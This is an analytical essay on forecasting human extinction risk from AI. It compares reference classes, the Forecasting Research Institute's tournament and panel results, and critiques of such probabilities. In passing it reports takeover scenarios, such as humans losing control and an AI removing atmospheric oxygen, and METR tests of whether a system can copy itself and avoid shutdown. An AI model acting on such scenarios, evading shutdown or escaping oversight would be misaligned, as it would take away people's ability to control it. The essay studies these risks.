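All these estimates assume that superhuman AGI exists. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) listed the probability that anyone develops AGI by a certain date as a separate question, and Freitas-Groff leaves it aside. His figures therefore cover the second and third stages together. A forecaster who puts the chance of superhuman AGI at 50% would have to halve them, which turns the 3.75% into about 1.9%.

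The date of 2070 is also a problem because his fifty years begin when AGI arrives. They would end in 2070 only if AGI had arrived in 2020. If it arrived in 2045, only 25 years would remain, and the estimate should fall between his ten-year and fifty-year averages of 1.0% and 3.75%.

The species class also combines the stages. Its 6.25% estimate is a one-in-eight chance that a clever new species becomes dominant, multiplied by a 50% chance of extinction. The 50% is the share of large animals lost and, like the earlier extinction figures, belongs to the third stage. The one-in-eight chance treats each living great ape species as a separate trial, so dividing by eight is inappropriate if humans became dangerous because of abilities the other apes lacked.

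### Reference-class tennis

Opponents in an argument can each choose a class that favours their side. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on AI risk, calls this "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In his example, one writer dismissed the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, as another belief in the coming of a new world, a class with an alleged success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson instead compared it with past jumps in the rate of growth, of which he counted perhaps four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. That comparison makes another jump look quite possible. *The Outside View isn’t magic* describes a similar dispute over whether a particular example belongs in a class at all.

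Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging. He answers that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of their base rates still suggests a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which classes someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

His last point is the most convincing. Using arithmetic means, a forecaster who considers only the species class gets 6.69%, while one who considers only known extinction risks gets 0.005%, about 1,200 times less. Once they see this, they can stop exchanging examples and argue about whether AI is more like a new species or an asteroid. He also observes that, among his classes, only the loss of large animals gives an extinction probability well above 20%. That is nearly right, apart from car recalls and the upper limits for inventions, so someone who expects almost certain doom has to rely on more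 than base rates.

The argument from the spread of base rates is weaker. A range is informative if the estimates are roughly a fair sample, but he chose them himself, and anyone could widen the range by adding another class. He added several low estimates to the species class by dividing the human figures by different numbers of apes and primates. People who disagree about AI will usually also disagree about which classes are plausible. He concedes in his conclusion that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large".

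Readers of the study soon proposed other classes. One suggested the other human species, arguing that AI would compete with us more directly than humans competed with elephants. Counting every disappearance would give the 100% in the earlier table of extinctions. Freitas-Groff replied that interbreeding should not count as extinction and that climate change probably explained most of the other losses. By his count, *Homo sapiens* may have wiped out about one of some 18 species in the genus, or 6%. He thought the evidence was too unclear to make this a separate class, but it led him to give more weight to animal species. The two estimates for this class differ by a factor of 18 because the two sides disagreed about what had happened to the species in it.

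Another reader worried that the low averages would create a false sense of security. The study lists reasons to distrust each class, including that AGI would have goals and might differ in kind from any intelligent species, and this reader thought those reasons outweighed the numbers. A superintelligence might, for example, remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to keep its machinery from rusting. Freitas-Groff leaves room for such inside-view arguments, since he offers his figures as priors for people to update. His own estimates of all these risks are higher than those priors.

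### Other uses of the same history

Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise with better data or corrected tables. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes the opposite position, that there are no historical precedents or even close analogies from which to infer the probability of an AI catastrophe. It uses illustrative scenarios instead, and examines how large a risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. That limit can be calculated without knowing the actual risk, but the calculation doesn't show whether the actual risk exceeds it.

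In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt studies two similar classes, disasters that killed many people and extinctions of other species. He looks for what the causes had in common rather than averaging the classes into a number for AI. Most causes were large natural events, organisms that could multiply among victims with no defences against them, or groups of people acting together. New technology by itself is not on the list, so he thinks a technology's newness alone should not move a forecast far from the base rate. AI worries him because it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps coordinate and seek power as groups of people do.

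## What forecasters did with base rates in tournaments on existential risk

Freitas-Groff's averages depend on classes and weights that he chose alone. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 169 people about many of the same risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, who had earned that title mostly on short-range political questions, and others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate. The institute wanted to know what each group would predict and whether either could persuade the other. The participants' written reasons show where they used base rates and where they relied on causal stories.

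### Rewards for questions that nobody can score

Published accounts differ on how many of the 169 participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. A 2025 post by the institute reverses those numbers. The post must be correct, because the summary also reports answers from 88 superforecasters to the AI questions.

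The tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams with people from their own group, then in teams with people from both groups, and finally looked at another team's reasoning. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

The organisers could score a forecast for 2024 against what happened, but they couldn't wait until 2100 to reward forecasts for that year. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed rewarding people on such questions for predicting what other forecasters would say. The tournament used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for every question about outcomes beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. Someone who thought the risk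 was 20% could say so and still score well by correctly predicting that most people would say 1%.

Reciprocal scoring rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which may not go with knowledge of the future. If everyone had started from the same bad base rate, the people who realised this would have scored best. The top fifth of scorers in each group gave lower estimates of AI extinction risk than the rest of their group, with medians of 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. If the score reflects accuracy, that is a reason to trust low estimates. But only five experts were in the top fifth, and the superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

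### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
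| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the superforecasters' extinction figure is 18% of their catastrophe figure, and the experts' is 25%. These percentages, which roughly measure how likely each group thought an AI catastrophe was to lead to extinction, differ by a factor of about 1.4. The groups' catastrophe figures differ by a factor of nearly six. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what any individual believed, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

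Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes at 0.0043% by 2100, or about 1 in 1.8 million a year. This fits the record of past hominin species, which seem to have died out at a rate of very roughly one in a million a year. Their estimate for extinction from AI is almost 90 times higher, so they did not treat humanity's long survival as a base rate for AI. The two groups also agreed where recent history offers an obvious base rate. For example, both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

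Some anchors came from other people's forecasts instead of history. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, later suspected that others had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the highest estimate a sensible person could give.

The wording of a question can also anchor forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. In the discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed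 the eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. According to the institute's announcement, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from different general views of how fragile the world is, which no reference class for AI would change.

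### Base rates and stories in the teams' reasons

In the written rationales that summarised each team's main arguments, base rates appeared most clearly in the arguments about whether anyone would build advanced AI. Several teams pointed out that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed, and were suspicious of new ones. Another team cited a recent tournament on the forecasting site Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks and overestimated it on the one benchmark related to safety.

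Both arguments use the track record of AI forecasts, but they support opposite conclusions. The first draws on decades of mostly vague predictions about a distant goal, while the second draws on a single year of precise questions about existing systems. The second record is a better guide to next year's benchmark scores, but neither has much to do with the date of AGI. A forecaster who cites only one of them could reach an early or a late date, depending on which.

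One team also used a base rate to argue that AI was very unlikely to kill 10% of humanity, but didn't say which class of events the rate came from. The choice of class greatly affects the estimate. Steinhardt's rate for disasters that killed at least a tenth of the world's population, about 0.2% a year, would give roughly a 14% chance of another by 2100. That rate includes disasters from any cause, and deaths spread over a longer period than the tournament allowed. If the class included only disasters caused by AI, the count would be zero.

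One team also drew reassurance from an analogy with animals, reasoning that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no reason to hunt down people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea, just as humans have no reason to exterminate raccoons. The second-species argument likewise compares AI's treatment of humans to humans' treatment of other species, but it uses a different animal. The conclusion depends on which animal is chosen, since a comparison with mammoths would suggest the opposite.

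Most arguments about how AI might kill people relied on causal reasoning. Sceptical teams argued that killing all but 5,000 people would require a large search effort with little benefit to the AI, since about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted groups. They also expected armed forces to resist. More worried teams replied that an AI could kill remote populations without looking for them, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere. Others suggested engineered diseases, or a cyberweapon that escapes its test and starts a nuclear war on the first of May. Each extra detail makes a scenario like the last one less probable, even if it also makes it easier to imagine.

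The teams also argued about the stage in between, when humans lose control. Optimists expected people to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and other critical systems, while pessimists expected them to hand over control for efficiency. The institute's list of main arguments does not cite past coups, conquests or losses of control over technology. Both sides predicted how governments and companies would behave in a new situation mostly from general impressions of how sensible they are.

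### Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of extinction if AGI existed by 2070. If superforecasters had given low estimates mainly because they doubted that AGI would arrive, assuming its arrival should have raised their estimates to about the experts' level. The first row of the table gives the tournament forecasts of only the people who answered this later survey, so the superforecasters' figure is 0.225% instead of 0.38%.

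| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' estimate rose more than fourfold, so doubts about the first of the three stages explain part of their low figure. But the experts' estimate tripled under the same assumption, so it was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The gap grew from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what would happen after AGI arrived.

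The delay between AGI's arrival and any harm may also matter. When the forecast period is extended by a century, the superforecasters' figure triples while the experts' hardly changes, and the ratio falls to a little over two. Some superforecasters apparently thought AGI might become dangerous, but only long after it arrived.

The comparison is flawed because the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later survey question was about human extinction and did not specify a cause. Anyone who took the survey question literally would have included nuclear war and disease. In the main tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% by 2100, the same as their answer when they assumed AGI, so the true effect of the assumption could be smaller than it looks. The survey also had no question about how likely humans were to lose control, so its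 results cannot separate the second stage from the third.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

Neither group changed its views much after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that supports their existing views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. They note that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts could also arise if these participants think the danger begins with superintelligence, since they would then give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

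The tournament covered dozens of questions, so its participants may have had too little time for AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

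| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
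| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a rich economy would not count, even if they never regained control.

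The two groups agreed that AI would outperform people at most cognitive work this century, but their dates for when it would become the main force in the world were four centuries apart. The question described this as AI having at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Some sceptics thought that physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. Many also expected society to respond well to early signs of danger, and doubted that AI systems would often develop harmful goals.

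Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the second-species argument and the past extinctions used to support it. Eight weeks of discussion did not persuade either group to adopt the other's reference class.

Forecasts converged only slightly, and little of that convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but only one cited a base rate. This person became less worried after learning more about how often other species died out after humans arose. Three others cited growing government and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, which changed how the risk was classified more than how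 concerned they were.

The study also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. A good crux has a large effect on the forecast and a reasonable chance of going either way. For example, a person who puts the risk at 25% might think an event has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average is still 25%, but either outcome would be informative.

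The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance and would have raised their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Questions about theoretical results did even less to narrow the gap. An in-principle solution to the problem of giving AI the right goals would have cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the sceptics' forecast.

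For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know what superforecasters would think in 2030, and the concerned group wanted to know what certain alignment researchers would think. Relying on people whose reasoning one trusts may be sensible, but two groups that both do this can keep disagreeing for a long time.

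### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
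|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single typical result favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about three to one. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but faster general progress in language models would raise all four, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

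The Olympiad result needs more caution than the others. Superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. If they hadn't, the question would still be open and wouldn't have counted against either group. When a question is about when something will happen, organisers can score it early only if the event happens soon. The benchmark questions were about fixed dates, so they don't have this problem.

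Despite their better AI forecasts, the experts were not more accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts had both been too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

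Forecasters who expected technology to advance more slowly than its supporters hope, as it usually does, would have done better on hydrogen and worse on AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was worried about AI, recalled that many colleagues saw the latest progress as more of the hype that had ended in disappointment before. They erred partly by choosing a poor reference class. The results are evidence against using past AI hype to predict progress in language models, but they are not evidence that all outside-view forecasts of AI fail.

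The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their long-range estimates and found correlations close to zero. People who had forecast well up to 2025 were neither consistently more nor consistently less worried about 2100. With so few questions, luck strongly affects the accuracy scores, which could hide a weak relationship. Nobody can currently use these scores to choose between the extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

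Correcting the superforecasters' timing would not necessarily bring them close to the experts. On the survey's median figures, a superforecaster who had underestimated AI progress and became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate from 0.225% to 1%. Faster progress might also change their views on whether people would have time to respond, but the benchmark results provide no direct evidence about that.

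### Extrapolating a trend instead of choosing a class

The institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

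A trend forecast is also an outside view, but it uses past values of the quantity being forecast instead of similar cases. The forecaster doesn't have to decide whether AI resembles a new species or a steam engine. They only need a series of past measurements and a reason to think that whatever has been driving the trend will continue.

METR's "time horizon", for example, is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In late April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours would take log₂(8/1.5), or about 2.4 doublings. If the horizon doubled every seven months, roughly the pace METR first reported, it would reach eight hours in about 17 months, in September 2027.

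The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median date for this milestone was 2030. That implies a doubling time of 18 to 23 months, so they expected progress to slow sharply. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which implies a doubling time of 8 to 13 months. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Both groups had expected about three and a half hours by the end of the year. The experts' date of 2030 already looks late, because the best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not necessarily 80% of the time.

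Forecasters who extrapolate a trend still have to choose a period and a curve. Progress in the past year may have been faster than over the past seven, and a straight line gives a different answer from a curve that doubles at regular intervals. Benchmark scores cannot rise above 100%, so their trends must eventually level off. A forecaster who picks the period and curve after seeing which give the preferred date faces a smaller version of the reference class problem.

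The good result for trend extrapolation is also for all 38 questions combined. Extrapolation did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule benefited for the same reasons, although it would have forecast AI benchmarks very badly. The result is a good reason to look at the trend first, but it does not prove that trends predict AI better than experts do.

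Forecasters have many useful trends for the first of the three stages, including computing power, spending and test scores. They have far fewer for the second. They could count how often AI systems evade restrictions, but that count would also rise if more people used AI or if developers looked harder for problems. For the third stage, human extinction, every past count is zero, so extending the trend gives zero however dangerous AI becomes.

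### Newer forecasts from a larger panel

In 2025, the institute began regularly surveying a panel that initially included 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which also surveys superforecasters and the general public.

One question in the institute's spring 2026 survey asked experts to compare AI with earlier technologies on the writer Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. These figures are something like weights on reference classes, chosen by a large group instead of one researcher. But they measure the size of AI's effect, not whether it would be good or bad, so the 11% is not the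 probability that AI will harm humans as humans have harmed other animals.

Among people who had also answered the previous summer, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose less, from 7.86 to 8.06. The two groups now give almost the same distribution, and the superforecasters expect METR's eight-hour milestone sooner than the experts do. In 2022, the superforecasters clearly tended to predict slower AI progress than the experts, but that difference has largely disappeared on these questions.

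Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform strong professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%. Davidson's base rate for a similar milestone was 20% by 2100. Moving from 20% to 80% would take evidence 16 times as likely if AGI is coming this century as if it is not, so anyone who started from his prior must have relied mostly on recent progress and other inside-view evidence.

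The next survey, in May and June, covered catastrophe instead of extinction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In 2030, AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one.

| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
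|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming very capable AI by 2030, this panel put the risk by 2100 slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The new panel is broader and probably includes fewer people who joined because they were worried about extinction. Anyone who quotes what "experts" think about AI risk is therefore choosing a reference class of experts, and that choice can affect the estimate as much as four years of new developments.

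The respondents mostly agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead people to take precautions before one killed a tenth of humanity. Respondents also forecast a smaller disaster, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which have happened many times without AI and so offer usable precedents.

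## The argument that AI risk has no reference class

Everyone in these tournaments and surveys had to give a number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should ignore such numbers. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, readers would ask for evidence, and people have stopped asking this of figures about AI. Their argument has five premises:

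1. A base rate is only as good as the similarity between the process behind the past events and the process behind the new one.
2. The classes proposed for AI risk reveal nothing about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.
3. No tested theory fills the gap, as physics does for asteroid strikes.
4. A forecaster's record on other questions is no evidence of skill at this one.
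5. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a number with no class, theory or relevant record behind it cannot provide one.

They conclude that probabilities of extinction from AI should not guide policy. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work or to companies using them.

### Similarity comes in degrees

Narayanan and Kapoor call extinction from AI "an event like no other", but they concede that its uniqueness is a matter of degree. Analysts always choose a reference class partly by intuition. For a coin toss, past tosses are a very reliable guide. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the dataset, which is good enough to price a policy. Past cases are a weaker guide to political events such as a Greek exit from the euro, and a far weaker one to extinction from AI.

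This concession weakens their conclusion, because if past events have a little in common with AI, base rates are weak evidence rather than worthless. A forecaster can use them, but only with a very wide range, since Freitas-Groff's two main classes gave average extinction risks about 1,200 times apart. Such weak evidence could still change the estimate of someone who started very close to zero or to certainty, but forecasters can't use it to choose between the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3%.

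### What a class for one stage can do

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss three classes: animal extinctions, transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They are right that none of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligence. But they leave out classes that other people chose for the stages they consider most uncertain, such as Davidson's class of ambitious research projects for the first stage and coups for the second. Those classes do constrain the answer, though only loosely.

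They also accept forecasts of AI milestones. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and they agreed. But the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they considered too narrow to matter for policy. So they think forecasters can predict some steps towards superintelligence, but doubt that the clearly defined steps are the important ones.

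A good reference class for one stage does little to narrow the final estimate if the other stages remain very uncertain. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that someone builds a superintelligence at 40% to 80%, and the chance of each of the two later stages at 1% to 50%. The chance of extinction is then between 0.004% and 20%, a factor of 5,000. If the forecaster learned that the first figure was exactly 60%, the range would narrow only to 0.006% to 15%, a factor of 2,500.

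Forecasters might still disagree even if every stage had a precedent. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates. Some were made by breaking an unprecedented disaster into a chain of events that have happened before, as forecasters could with Greece. For a pandemic that starts with laboratory research on influenza, a worker must be infected and containment must then fail. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model of this risk, and their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

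Chains also go wrong when forecasters treat related steps as independent. The blogger titotal recalls in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that in 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by splitting the race into six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won. Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking that a candidate who survives the early stages is probably strong enough to survive the later ones. Similarly, an AI system able to escape human control might also be unusually able to cause extinction.

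### Asteroids and the missing theory

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept estimates of one unprecedented risk, a catastrophic asteroid strike. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency changes with energy, so they can extrapolate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions from physics indicate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

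Data may not be enough to make a forecast without a theory. In another of titotal's examples, researchers compiled more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Extending the line to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorism causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extension covers seven more. Changing the slope by 1 would change the estimate by a factor of ten million, and the slope had varied by more than that during the 50 years.

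The figure also depends on the model being right. Someone who thought the model had a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it was, would put the total risk at about 1 in 100,000, over 3,000 times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can be used to calculate the probability of its own failure. A careful forecaster's final number is therefore always partly a guess, even when it comes mostly from a good model.

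AI has neither a long record of smaller disasters nor a tested theory to base forecasts on. Some researchers have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people would keep control of AGI.

Even for asteroids, physics gives us only part of a risk estimate. As titotal notes, we can estimate how often a very large one will head for the Earth, but we have no reliable way to estimate whether people would deflect it. Nearly all the uncertainty about AI is of the second kind, because it depends on what developers and governments do.

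A forecast of asteroid risk can start from what the risk would be if nobody responded. AI has no such baseline. It wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies work on controlling their systems partly because customers want products that follow instructions. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep reducing each risk about as much as they do now. That assumption makes estimates easier to compare, but it's hard to say what it means for systems that nobody has built.

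### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't replace an explanation of a forecast. They say nobody should believe someone who called many elections correctly and then announced that aliens would land within a year, because the skill is unlikely to carry over. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk, which gives their argument some support.

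They add that a habit of exaggerating small risks would be very hard to detect from forecasters' scores. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G predict two separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities and report them, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

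The numbers are so large because F and G differ on only 1% of events, and G scores only slightly worse on those. If G's floor is ε, its average disadvantage per forecast is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score and ε³/3 under the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, these are 0.000025 and 0.0000003, while luck moves a single score by roughly 0.5 and 0.2. The number of forecasts needed grows with the square of the ratio of luck to disadvantage, so it grows as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, which give the hundred million and the trillion. With the constants included, the totals are about two billion and two trillion.

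But these totals assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, they get identical scores on the 99% of events where they agree, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 shared questions would be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody could detect the exaggeration is therefore too strong for a tournament with shared questions. Anyone could also see from G's forecasts that G never goes below 1%, although it would take outcomes to show that this was a mistake.

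Only about five of those 1,000 questions would concern events that happened, and those five would largely decide the comparison. In *Comparing tail forecasts*, Coelho (2026) proves a similar result for forecasts of extreme values, such as very large financial losses. The difference between two forecasters' scores is known in advance unless an extreme outcome occurs, so the effective sample size is the number of extreme outcomes, not the number of forecasts.

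Earthquake researchers can get enough rare events to compare forecasts by dividing a region into many cells and scoring the forecasts across all of them. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines cases with 2,000 to 20,000 cells, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, which gives an expected total of about 2 to 20 earthquakes. It recommends checking in advance whether a score could distinguish the forecasts with that much data. Forecasts of human extinction would fail this check because extinction can happen only once.

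A better scoring rule would not solve the problem. Under a "proper" scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution of outcomes from one that is wrong about the extremes. The paper proposes separate checks on extreme forecasts, but these also require some extreme outcomes for comparison.

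### Whether the errors make the risk look too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of AI risk are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has a reason to report one near the top of that range.

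The point about scoring is weaker than it looks, because the forecast with the best expected score is also the right one for making decisions. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%, that forecast is the mean, 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, 0.1%, may be closer to what the forecaster really believes. But a one-in-three chance of a 10% risk is enough to make the total risk more than 3%.

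Other incentives push estimates down. When no rare event has occurred, the forecaster who gave it the lower probability scores better. Coelho finds that a standard statistical test, the Diebold–Mariano test, then tends to show the less cautious forecaster as significantly better, even when that forecaster is worse. In 250-day comparisons of forecasts for seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results in favour of the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those in favour of the more cautious one. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes a warning that people on Metaculus can safely predict survival, because points won't matter if everybody dies.

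Narayanan and Kapoor say they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and they set them aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. That argument is about who has to justify a policy, and it doesn't show that the risk estimates are too high.

### Why give a number at all

Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Suppose engineers conclude that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. People are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the three chances are very different. Percentages distinguish them better than adding more adverbs would.

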